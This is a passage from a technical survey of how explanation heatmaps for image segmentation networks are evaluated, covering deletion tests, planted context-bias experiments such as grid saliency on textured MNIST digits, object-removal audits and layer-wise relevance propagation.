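Benchmarks of this kind are new in segmentation, though *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) had already compared explanation methods for 3D scans on measures including faithfulness and sensitivity. Sakib and colleagues used photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. For each photograph, they used the hand-drawn mask of the foreground class with the most pixels as R. They tested three pretrained convolutional networks: DeepLabV3, FCN and the smaller LRASPP.

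Two of the four explanation methods were Seg-Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell gradient method, Seg-XRes-CAM. The third, region masking, is occlusion with a fixed grid of squares. The fourth method, which Sakib and colleagues propose themselves, fuses the Seg-XRes-CAM map A_g with the region-masking map A_r:

A = 0.65 · A_g ⊙ (1 + 0.35 · A_r) + 0.35 · A_r

All maps have values from 0 to 1 before they are fused. A pixel with a gradient value of 0.8 ends up at 0.52 if its square has the lowest masking value and at 1.05 if its square has the highest, so the masking result can change the pixel's final value by a factor of about two.

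Region masking had the largest target deletion drop and the smallest off-target drop, but it was the least stable. Seg-XRes-CAM was the most stable method and the fastest. The fused map came in between: it had a larger target deletion drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on Pascal VOC, and it was more stable than region masking. It also beat Seg-Grad-CAM in every run that compared them. Insertion gave nearly the opposite order:

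| Method | Place on deletion | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region masking | 1st | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Fused map | 2nd | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | below the fused map | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | below the fused map | 0.281 | 0.123 |

Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the insertion test favouring broad maps, and they don't use that test to rank the methods. Their choice is defensible, but "most faithful" here only means most faithful according to one particular way of testing.

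The 17 wins are also not fully independent. They come from three networks, two of the runs only vary the method's settings, and the SBD photographs also come from the Pascal collection. The researchers ran no significance tests and included no random ranking as a control. They also didn't test a transformer, which could change the order. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared 11 heatmap methods on three classifiers and found that the rankings varied significantly with the architecture.

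### What leakage measures

In the benchmark, Seg-XRes-CAM had an unusually high average absolute off-target drop of 0.982 on Pascal VOC. Most of this came from DeepLabV3, where the drop was about 2.565, compared with 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. The drop was high in both DeepLabV3 runs, so Sakib and colleagues attribute it to the network rather than to chance.

A score cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so a value above 1 means that covering pixels outside the object raised the region score in at least some images. The absolute value hides the direction of the change. A few images could account for the high average. Since R is the hand-drawn mask, it includes objects that the network mostly missed, and their region scores are close to zero. If covering pixels outside such an object raises its score from 0.02 to 0.10, the result is 4, which adds as much to the average as 40 images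 whose scores fell by 10 percent. Sakib and colleagues released their results for every image, so others can check this explanation.

Rises in the score may also explain why region masking did well in the off-target test. Region masking ranks squares by how much covering each one lowers the score. If covering its top-ranked squares together has little effect, covering the squares another method picks should not lower the score much more, unless those squares matter only in combination. The larger values for the gradient methods therefore probably come partly from pixels that had been holding the score down, so that covering them raised it.

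A bigger difficulty is that leakage depends on the network as well as the heatmap. The network from the first section, for example, recognises trams by the rails beneath them. Suppose two heatmaps for a tram both have a target drop of 0.44. One marks the rails as the main evidence outside the tram. Covering the rails lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, which gives a leakage of 1.5. The other marks the sky instead. Covering the sky lowers the score only to 0.89, which gives a leakage of 0.025. The second heatmap is far better by this measure, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the rails, which a safety evaluator needs to know.

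Localisation scores, which measure how much of the heat lies on the labelled object, have the same defect. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that they penalise a faithful heatmap if the model relies on context. An evaluator can still use the off-target drop as a signed measure of how much the network depends on the marked surroundings.

The two drops are also hard to compare directly. If an object fills 10 percent of the image, the top 20 percent of pixels inside it make up 2 percent of the image, while the top 20 percent outside it make up 18 percent, so the off-target test covers nine times as many pixels.

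### Six methods on buildings

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, count correctly and wrongly labelled pixels after covering parts of the image, instead of using a region score. They compared six CAM methods on the WHU Building Dataset, which consists of images taken from above. For the main results they treated every pixel with a heat value above 0.4 as highlighted, and then ran the network on edited images:

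- without the highlighted pixels,
- with only the highlighted pixels,
- with the highlighted pixels and all pixels that belong to buildings, according to either the true mask or the network's own prediction.

On the intact images, the network found 93.6 percent of the building pixels and had an IoU of 0.89. The table shows how many percentage points of the building pixels it lost when the highlighted pixels were missing, and its IoU on the other edited images:

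| Method | Building pixels lost without highlights | IoU, highlights only | IoU, highlights and true buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 44.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8.0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.9 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.9 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Using the predicted buildings instead of the true ones changed the last column by no more than 0.01. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that Score-CAM is the most reliable of the six. (Their discussion quotes higher figures for some of these tests than their own tables contain. The figures here are from the tables.)

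Score-CAM may lead partly because it highlights a larger area. A threshold on heat values allows the highlighted area to differ in size between methods, and Hammoud and colleagues describe Score-CAM as highlighting broader regions around the buildings. A method that highlights more has an advantage in every test, because it removes more of the image in one test and keeps more in the others. Sakib and colleagues avoided this by covering the same share of pixels for every method.

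A simple control is also missing. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a heatmap with the best trivial alternative, not only with a random one. In segmentation, the predicted mask is an obvious candidate. Covering every pixel the network labelled "building" would presumably make it miss most of the buildings, so the mask could well beat Score-CAM without explaining anything.

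When Hammoud and colleagues gave the network only the pixels that Grad-CAM had highlighted, it labelled 73 percent of the non-building pixels as buildings, compared with 1.4 percent on intact images. When they added all the true building pixels, the figure was still 52 percent, and the network missed 42 percent of the buildings even though they were fully visible. They take these results as proof that the network needs the surroundings. That may be true, but the network had also never been trained on images with large parts missing, which could explain the errors too.

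### Covered images are unfamiliar

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to name the object was still in the picture, so the original network's accuracy fell largely because the images were unlike any it had been trained on.

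A deletion test on an unchanged network therefore mixes the effect of losing evidence with the effect of unfamiliar input. Changing what replaces the deleted pixels does not separate the two. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that removed information most effectively also moved the image away from the training data fastest. Using another model to generate a realistic replacement did not solve the problem either. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, which at least prevents one arbitrary colour from deciding the ranking.

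Insertion has a similar problem because it starts with an unfamiliar image. According to *Back to the Baseline*, insertion favours heatmaps that make the image recognisable to the model in as few steps as possible. This may be why Seg-Grad-CAM's broad maps did well on insertion in Sakib's benchmark, because a connected piece of a bus is probably easier for a network to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels.

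Deletion tests that cover pixels also favour explanation methods that cover pixels. Region masking covers squares of the image and ranks them by how far the region score falls. The deletion test then covers the highest-ranked pixels and measures the fall in the same score. If the network responds to the grey squares themselves, that response affects both the map and the test. The fused map includes the region-masking map, so the fact that it outperforms Seg-XRes-CAM is not independent evidence that combining two sources makes a map more faithful. Score-CAM has a similar advantage in the buildings study because it weights each feature map by the network's output for an image masked with that map.

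Other methods go further and search for the map that scores best on such a test. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* describes one that looks for a small region sufficient to reproduce the mask, which should suit it to any test that keeps only the highlighted pixels. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised a classifier's insertion curve directly and then examined the network's internal computation. A high score shows that the chosen pixels control the output along that series of altered images, but not that the network processed the original image in the same way. Results for methods that build their maps by covering pixels or optimising a test score should be confirmed with a different kind of test.

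### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the heatmap method, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with replaced pixels, a fall in accuracy points to lost information rather than unfamiliar input.

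The first test of retraining after feature removal used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. The features were deliberately ranked with the uninformative ones highest, then removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 percent of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

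On three photograph collections, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad were no better than a random ranking, even though SmoothGrad produces cleaner pictures. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. The plain gradient had passed the sanity checks, so a heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still fail to highlight the information that matters most.

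ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. A segmentation version would also require computing heatmaps for every training image and choosing a target region in each.

Retraining also means that the test measures a different network from the original, which matters even more in a safety evaluation. If a developer removes the rails from every picture and retrains the tram network, the new network can learn to recognise trams by their bodies. Accuracy then stays high and the rails appear unimportant, although the original network relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue has been removed. Shortcuts are often redundant in this way because the training images contain both the shortcut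 and the proper evidence.

In segmentation, the result of a deletion test can also reflect the shape of the removed area instead of its content, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes. If a heatmap covers a bus exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bus, and a retrained network could learn to outline the patch. Its IoU would then stay high even though the heatmap had marked all the evidence.

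ROAD, an alternative that needs less computation, leaves the network unchanged and fills each gap with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels, plus some noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it together with an ordinary deletion test. The filling makes the edges of the gap less obvious, but the resulting image is still artificial, and the findings on realistic fillings in *Back to the Baseline* suggest that ROAD can only reduce the problem.

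### Stable maps

Stability tests use images that are much closer to the originals, but a heatmap can be stable without being faithful to the network. For example, an edge detector would do well on these tests even though it ignores the network.

In *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024) applied four explanation methods to Cityscapes street scenes and varied the brightness. The plain gradient was by far the most stable, with a change of 0.005 for cars, compared with 0.043 for Grad-CAM and about 0.2 for the two methods that remove parts of the image. But the gradient's strongest values covered only 0.1 percent of the cars.

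Both figures partly reflect how they were calculated. The stability measure compares the average heat of two maps, so heat could move from a car to the pavement without changing the score. A plain gradient map also tends to have a few extreme pixels and low values elsewhere, which keeps the average small and leaves little of any object above a high threshold. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller ranked Grad-CAM first and dropped the plain gradient because its heatmaps were hard to interpret. They did not run a deletion test, so their ranking is little evidence of faithfulness.

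Sakib and colleagues compare whole maps pixel by pixel, which is a better measure, but they change the images only mildly, with a strength setting of 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Fog or a new MRI scanner can alter an image far more and may also change the network's prediction. If the prediction changes, a faithful heatmap should change too, and a high correlation with the old one would be a warning sign. An evaluator who wants to rely on heatmaps in fog would have to compute them on foggy images and repeat the deletion test on those images.

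## Experiments that plant a known context bias

Researchers can train a network on images to which they have added a misleading cue. They then know what a faithful heatmap should mark, and can check which explanation methods mark it. They can't compare a heatmap with the right answer in a deletion test, because nobody knows in advance what the network relied on.

### What counts as the right answer

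In these experiments, a correct explanation shows the evidence that the network uses, even if that evidence is bad. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the true explanation as the features that influence the prediction, including spurious ones. If a network recognises trams by their rails, the correct heatmap highlights the rails, not the vehicle. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the object's outline cannot stand in for the true explanation, because the model may also use the background.

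A planted-bias experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers build training images in which a cue and a class occur together more often than chance.
2. They train one network on these images, and a control network on images in which the cue is equally common with every class.
3. They test both networks on images in which the cue carries no information. If the first network does much worse on the chosen class, it has learned to rely on the cue.
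4. They compute heatmaps for both networks and measure how much of the heat falls on the cue.

Without the third step, a heatmap that does not mark the cue could be correct, because the network may not have used the cue. The control network matters because some heatmaps mark whatever stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this on classifiers that told animals from vehicles. Image lightness predicted the class in some training sets but not in others. On darkened or brightened test images, the heatmaps assigned importance to lightness in much the same way whether or not it had predicted the class in training. A heatmap that marks a planted cue is therefore evidence that the network relies on the cue only if the control network's heatmap does not mark it as well.

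### How grid saliency works

*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design for segmentation, along with an explanation method for finding context bias. The method, grid saliency, looks for the smallest part of an object's surroundings that the network needs to keep its prediction. It first paints everything outside the target region R in a single colour, so only the object is visible. An optimiser then restores parts of the surroundings until class c is about as probable inside R as it was in the original image.

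In symbols, the context map A is the one that minimises

λ · Σ A + (1/|R|) Σ max(p_c(i, j; x) − p_c(i, j; x_A), 0), with the second sum over all pixels (i, j) in R

where

x_A = A ⊙ x + (1 − A) ⊙ x_R

Here x_R is the image with everything outside R painted a plain colour. The values of A run from 0 to 1. The mixed image x_A shows the original surroundings where A is 1 and the plain colour where A is 0. The object is visible in both the original image and x_R, so it stays visible in x_A whatever A is.

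The first term penalises every part of the surroundings that the optimiser restores, with weight λ. The second term is the average shortfall in the probability of class c inside R. The maximum with zero prevents gains in one part of R from offsetting losses in another. If the probability rises by 0.1 in one half of the object and falls by 0.1 in the other, the average shortfall is 0.05, whereas the mean score over R would not change.

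An invented example shows how the two terms work together. A network gives every pixel of a tram a "tram" probability of 0.90, which drops to 0.50 when the surroundings are grey. Suppose each restored cell of the map costs 0.05:

| Surroundings restored | Cost of area | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two cells of rails | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Two cells of rails, one of sky | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
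| Twelve cells, everything around the tram | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The map with the two cells of rails has the lowest total. If the penalty per cell were 0.25 instead, restoring nothing would give the lowest total, even though the network would depend on the rails just as much. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper was published, complained that it was unclear how to set λ. The published version tests a range of settings, and the results changed only gradually.

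The map is deliberately coarse, with 4 × 4 cells for the small test images, and the software enlarges it to the size of the image. With one value per pixel, the optimiser could find a fine speckle that pushes the network towards class c without showing anything meaningful. The optimiser starts with every cell at 0.5, takes 100 steps, and sets values below 0.2 to zero at each step. Hoyer and colleagues then compare the result with an empty map and keep whichever has the lower total.

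An empty map is thus a legitimate result. Hoyer and colleagues take it to mean that the network can recognise the object without its context. On street scenes, empty maps typically occurred for large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians. But context may still mislead the network about other objects. A network might recognise a tram from its body alone and still label a bus "tram" when there are rails beneath it. The map for the tram would be empty, and only a map for the mislabelled bus, with c set to "tram", could reveal the problem.

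Grid saliency also finds only context that supports class c, because restoring context that lowers the probability of c does not improve the optimiser's objective.

### Digits on two textures

The toy images are greyscale and measure 64 × 64 pixels. Each contains one handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection, enlarged and filled with a texture. A second texture covers the upper half of the background and a third covers the lower half. The network has to outline the digit and name it, so there are ten digit classes and a background class.

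To plant a bias, Hoyer and colleagues tied one digit to one background texture, which appeared at random in the upper or lower half. They used five textures and all ten digits, which makes 50 pairs, and built two versions of the data for each pair:

- With a strong bias, the texture appears if and only if the digit does.
- With a weak bias, the texture always appears with the digit but also turns up at the usual rate with other digits.

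Even the weak bias gives the network a lot of information. There are 25 textures, so if the other digits use them equally often, about 8 percent of their images contain the tied texture. An image with that texture then shows the tied digit nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

Each training set had 50,000 images and each test set had 1,000. The main network was a U-Net with VGG16, an older convolutional network, as its encoder. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the digit tied to the texture was clearly lower than the control network's, and lower still under the strong bias, so the networks had learned to use the texture. The bias also affected similar-looking digits. When the texture was tied to 9, the network did worse on 4 as well, probably because it classified a 4 on that texture as 9. Grid saliency did not show this side effect because it identifies context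 that supports a class, and the texture counted against 4.

### Detection and localisation scores

Let C be all the pixels outside the digit, and C_bias those in the half of the image with the tied texture. Hoyer and colleagues compute two scores from a context map A:

Detection = (sum of A over C) / |C|

Localisation = (sum of A over C_bias) / (sum of A over C)

Detection is the average heat across the whole surroundings. It should be high for the tied digit and low for the others. Localisation is the share of that heat in the correct half, so a map with evenly spread heat scores about 0.5.

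Neither score is enough alone. For example, if every cell in a 4 × 4 map is 0.5, detection and localisation are both 0.5, ignoring the area of the digit. If one cell in the correct half is 1 and the rest are 0, localisation is a perfect 1.0 but detection is only 0.06. Raising λ shrinks the map, which tends to improve localisation but reduce detection.

Grid saliency localised the bias with a score above 0.9 under both the strong and the weak bias. Its detection score was clearly higher for the tied digit than for the others. The results were similar when Hoyer and colleagues replaced the encoder with ResNet18 or MobileNetv2. The method worked on biased test images, which is useful because developers often have no unbiased ones.

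Hoyer and colleagues compared grid saliency with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over versions of the image from black to full brightness. All three stayed near 0.5 on localisation. Integrated gradients had detection scores similar to those of grid saliency for the tied digit, but it also gave high scores to digits without a planted bias. A user would need a threshold to separate real findings from false alarms, which is hard to set when the bias is weak. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not detect the bias reliably. Their scores depended heavily on the texture, and for some textures they put more heat on the wrong half. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to gradients being sensitive to fine patterns.

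This comparison has an advantage over most deletion tests in that its scoring does not favour methods that cover pixels, because the scores depend on where the texture is rather than on how the network reacts to covered pixels. But the terms were not quite equal, because grid saliency sets low values to zero during the search, whereas the gradient maps keep theirs. Faint heat everywhere pulls a localisation score towards 0.5. For example, a map with twice as much heat in the correct half scores only 0.67, although comparing the halves would show which one mattered. Another NeurIPS reviewer questioned how comparable the two kinds of method are at all.

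SmoothGrad also did better in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2024), which tested classifiers trained on synthetic brain images with a planted bias region. The SmoothGrad maps highlighted that region more strongly than maps from a network trained without the bias. When two mitigation methods nearly eliminated the performance gap between patient groups, the highlighting fell to about the unbiased level. These maps were averages over many images of the same anatomy, which should suppress noise that would spoil a single map. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence against reading single gradient maps as proof of context bias, but weaker evidence that gradients contain no trace of it.

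### An easy cue to find

The planted texture filled either the top or bottom half of the image, so a method could localise it by highlighting any part of the correct half. A score above 0.9 on this task doesn't show that grid saliency could find a strip of rail or a small mark on a scan.

Real cues can be much smaller. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studied ultrasound images of fetuses, on which clinicians place text and small measuring marks called calipers. A network trained on about 3,000 such images relied partly on these marks. Digitally removing them from the test images lowered the Dice score from 0.77 to 0.71 for views of the head and from 0.76 to 0.72 for the cervix. In recordings of real examinations, the predicted outlines also shifted while the clinician was adding marks to a frozen image, so the drop is not only an effect of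 the digital editing.

A second shortcut in the same study involves no visible mark. In a commonly used collection of skin photographs, most lesions are near the centre. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image, which provides information about how close a pixel is to the edge. A U-Net trained on these photographs learned to treat pixels near the edge as background and missed lesions there. Grid saliency could not expose this because it leaves the object in place and repaints the rest of the image, so the object's distance to the edge never changes. Lin and colleagues did not test any explanation method on either shortcut.

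Even in the toy data, the correct explanation for a single image is uncertain, because the drop in IoU only shows that a network used the texture across many images. The network might still recognise a very clear 2 by its shape alone, in which case an empty map would be faithful for that image and the localisation score would be undefined.

### Riders, bicycles and buildings

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to DeepLabv3+ with a small encoder, MobileNetv2, using the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. The saliency map had 16 × 32 cells, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of a full-size image. Small objects gave noisy results with cells this large, so the main analysis included only objects of at least 10,000 pixels. This threshold excludes distant pedestrians, whom driving software also has to detect.

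For each object, the researchers used the hand-drawn labels to total the map's heat by pixel class. They compared these totals with the classes in a band of pixels around the objects. Road, vegetation and buildings made up much of the band around riders, but the heat shifted mainly to bicycles. For cars, the heat was mostly on road, pavement and other cars.

They also looked at mistakes, with R set to the part of an object that received a particular label and a lower size limit of 625 pixels. The table gives the share of the heat on three classes of surroundings:

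| True class | Predicted class | Images | Bicycle | Building | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 13% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 12% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 9% |

The heat follows the predicted class more closely than the true one. Riders misclassified as "person" have a similar share of heat on buildings to real pedestrians, and pedestrians misclassified as "rider" have almost as much heat on bicycles as real riders. This is consistent with the network using a nearby bicycle as evidence for "rider" and defaulting to "person" without one.

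Other explanations also fit the shift from bicycle to building. In one of the paper's examples, the network labels a cyclist's legs "rider" and the upper body "person". Legs are next to the bicycle, while heads and shoulders are more often in front of buildings. If the network often splits riders this way, part of the shift may only reflect which half of the body it mislabelled. Readers cannot check this from the published numbers because the table of errors has no matching figures for each group's surroundings. Some groups are also tiny, such as the eight images of cars labelled "motorcycle".

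The selection of maps also limits the conclusions. Hoyer and colleagues excluded empty maps and maps that did not reduce the shortfall to 0.1 or less. These exclusions and the size limit left 39 images with riders and 45 with pedestrians in the main analysis. The percentages therefore show which context the network used when it needed some, but not how often it needed any.

Cityscapes has no planted bias, so these maps can't be checked against a known one. Hoyer and colleagues call the explanations sensible and faithful, but a link between riders and bicycles shows only that they are sensible.

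A single photograph of a cow provides more direct evidence. The network labelled the cow "horse", and the map for that label marked the road under the cow. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the animal "cow". This shows that the context caused the error in this image, but not that the road alone did, because the rest of the surroundings was removed too.

In another of their examples, a photograph of a train, the map for DeepLabv3+ marked the rails when the encoder was MobileNetv2 but not when it was the more powerful Xception. One picture is little evidence for comparing encoders, but it is a reason not to assume that current networks need the same context as a small network from 2018.

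### Later tests on segmentation networks

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full design on segmentation networks, planting a context bias and scoring each explanation method. The toy data remained available. Vinogradova and colleagues include it in the Seg-Grad-CAM code as a demonstration, without detection or localisation scores. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) plants a correlation in segmentation data to study wrong labels, not explanations.

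The closest newer test is in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*. Its artificial images contain small pictures of clothing and bags. Three of them form a triangle and the others lie at random, and a U-Net has to segment only the three in the triangle. The idea comes from *Is the U-Net Directional-Relationship Aware?* (2022), which designed such images so that a network can only succeed by learning how the objects are arranged. The test compared three methods by keeping only the parts of the image that each marked. It measured the Dice score between the new and the original prediction, and the area kept as a multiple of the segmented objects' area:

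| Method | Dice with original prediction | Area kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM (threshold 0.1) | 0.55 | 16.9 |
| RISE (threshold 0.4) | 0.98 | 5.8 |
| MiSuRe | 0.97 | 0.6 |

Seg-Grad-CAM did badly even though it kept far more of the image than the others. MiSuRe, which optimises for this kind of test, preserved the prediction while keeping less than the full objects, mainly their outlines. The result doesn't show whether a map reveals the network's reliance on the arrangement, because all three objects belong to the segmented area and keeping their outlines also preserves the triangle. A stricter test could set R to one object and check whether the map marks the other two.

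*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer network, a SegFormer that marks where a surgeon removing a gallbladder can safely cut. In the training images, the tips of the cutting tools are usually in the safe zone, so the network could learn to follow the tools. To test this, the researchers compared its predictions on pairs of video frames in which the tools had moved but the background had hardly changed. They then trained a network on images with tools pasted in at random positions. Its predictions agreed more closely across the pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and by 9 in the least consistent cases.

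Protserov and colleagues also simulated a change of lighting, since surgeons usually point the light at the area where they are working. When the light pointed at the predicted safe zone, up to 5 percent of the pixels first marked as dangerous could switch to safe. Training with random lighting reduced this to 1.5 percent. They needed no heatmaps because they already suspected that the tools and the light influenced the predictions. Their measurements could serve as the known answer in a test of heatmaps on real images, where the cue is much smaller than half the picture.

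Recent work on classifiers has made planted cues more varied. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and ties each class to a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the images, compared with 10 percent by chance, so researchers can see how strong a bias must be for a method to detect it. The tint has no location, which makes it a useful test of methods that can only highlight regions of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very small shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books to challenge coarse heatmaps. Both datasets come with exact object outlines, so adapting them to segmentation would mostly require training a different network.

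## Audits of what trained networks rely on

An auditor of a network trained on ordinary photographs does not know in advance which misleading cues, if any, the network has learned. One such audit, using grid saliency, found the link between riders and bicycles on Cityscapes. In another approach, object removal, the auditor deletes an object from a photograph and checks whether the labels of everything else stay the same. In concept analysis, the auditor traces a prediction back to single channels inside the network and works out what each channel responds to.

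### Removing cars from the street

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from photographs in ADE20k, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with hand-drawn masks for 140 classes. They treated 90 classes as removable and excluded the rest, which are backgrounds such as sky, road and wall that are usually too large to replace convincingly. For the same reason, they removed only objects that filled less than 30 percent of the image. They cut out each object along its mask, with a small margin, and used an inpainting network to fill the hole with plausible background. The inpainting network had no access to the segmentation network, so it could not learn to fill holes in ways that cause segmentation errors.

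The segmentation network was UperNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, a convolutional design from 2018, and its mean IoU over all classes was 0.377. Shetty and colleagues ran it on each photograph before and after the removal, and computed how often removing class b affects class a:

Affected(a, b) = (number of images in which the IoU of a changes by at least α) / (number of images that contain both a and b)

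Removing cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21 percent of images and of the pavement in 22 percent. In one example, the network then marked pavement where there was only road. It had apparently relied on cars to tell the two grey surfaces apart, and this reliance would be dangerous in a vehicle. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50 percent of images, often changing the label from "pot" to "trash can". Shetty and colleagues consider this dependence harmless because a pot without a plant looks like a bin.

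The audit tests every removable class against every other class, so nobody had to suspect beforehand that the network relied on cars. This is an advantage over most of the tests described so far, but the audit covers only labelled objects. It cannot detect reliance on shadows or on an object's position in the image.

The percentages depend on the threshold α and include improvements as well as losses. Most of the changes were losses, but removing an armchair improved the segmentation of chairs and sofas, probably because the model had fewer similar objects to confuse.

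### Missing cars or bad editing

Removing an object from a photograph might confuse the network through editing faults, even if the object was irrelevant. Shetty and colleagues give two reasons to think this was not the main cause of the changes in output. Most removals had little effect on most classes, whereas editing faults should disturb all of them. They also painted over an area of the same shape at the mirrored position, leaving the car in place, and the network's output hardly changed. However, they show this control for only a few images, and the mirrored area can fall on a wall or the sky, where a badly painted patch is less likely to be mistaken for pavement.

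Unedited photographs provide better evidence. Shetty and colleagues compared the IoU on images with and without cars, for the original network and for one that they had trained on edited images as well:

| Network | Road, 258 images with cars | Road, 149 images without | Pavement, with cars | Pavement, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained on edited images too | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

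The original network was much worse on streets without cars. Such streets may also be harder for other reasons. For example, more of them may be country lanes with no clear kerb. The additional training narrowed the gap between images with and without cars from 0.18 to 0.14 for road and from 0.27 to 0.19 for pavement. This suggests that the missing cars caused part of the gap, but most of it remained.

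The choice of objects to remove during training strongly affected the results. When Shetty and colleagues chose them at random, the mean IoU fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because the selection included beds, sofas and mountains that the inpainting network could not replace well. The best version mostly removed classes that the segmentation network already segmented well, and penalised it for still predicting the removed class where the object had been. Its mean IoU was 0.385, and context changes affected the road in 9 percent of images and the pavement in 14 percent. These last two figures are weaker evidence than the results on unedited photographs, because the same inpainting network produced the training and test images, and the segmentation network may simply have adapted to inpainted images.

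In a smaller experiment limited to cars, roads and pavements, Shetty and colleagues trained on images with at least two of these classes and tested on images with just one. Adding edited images to the training set raised the score from 0.52 to 0.65. But when the training set already included images with a single class, adding edited images lowered the overall score from 0.774 to 0.742. The edited images therefore seem most useful when the training data lack examples of objects out of context.

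### Newer removal tests

Audits still use object removal, now with better image editing. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes an audit of driving models that turn camera images and language into driving actions. The audit uses an image generator from Google's Gemini family to remove each detected object from a scene, one at a time. The generator fills the gap realistically, so the edited image should be more familiar to the driving model than one with a black patch.

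Realistic filling also has a drawback, because what replaces the object depends on the generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of models that describe images, tested for this by recreating all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of inpainting model, and its main findings held. An audit of a segmentation network could include the same check.

In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) replaced objects instead of removing them. The two images in each of their 3,673 pairs differ in a single object, such as a blue bus in the original and a yellow taxi in the copy. They asked models that segment images from written instructions to mark the bus in the copy. The correct answer is an empty mask, but the models often marked the replacement. Li and colleagues attribute this to reliance on context, though a model might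 also mark a taxi because it resembles a bus, or because it has had little training in returning an empty mask. Training on such pairs reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the object and changed its surroundings, for example by putting a teddy bear in snow and prompting the models for a "polar bear". SAM 3 accepted the misleading name in 7.9 percent of 593 images, compared with 70.5 percent for YOLO-World and 98.1 percent for Grounded SAM 2. Grounded SAM 2 also accepted most wrong names in their other tests.

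### Passing relevance back through the network

Concept analysis can find cues that have no label in the dataset. The method described here builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides the credit for a prediction, called relevance (r), among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, applied LRP to segmentation as follows:

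1. They run the network on the image and store the activation of every neuron.
2. They take the pixels that the network assigned to class c as the target region R. The class-c output of each of these pixels gets a relevance of 1, and every other output gets 0.
3. Each neuron j passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

 r(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · r_j

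Here z_ij is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and z_j is the sum of all the contributions to j.
4. Each neuron i adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds, and step 3 repeats one layer further back.

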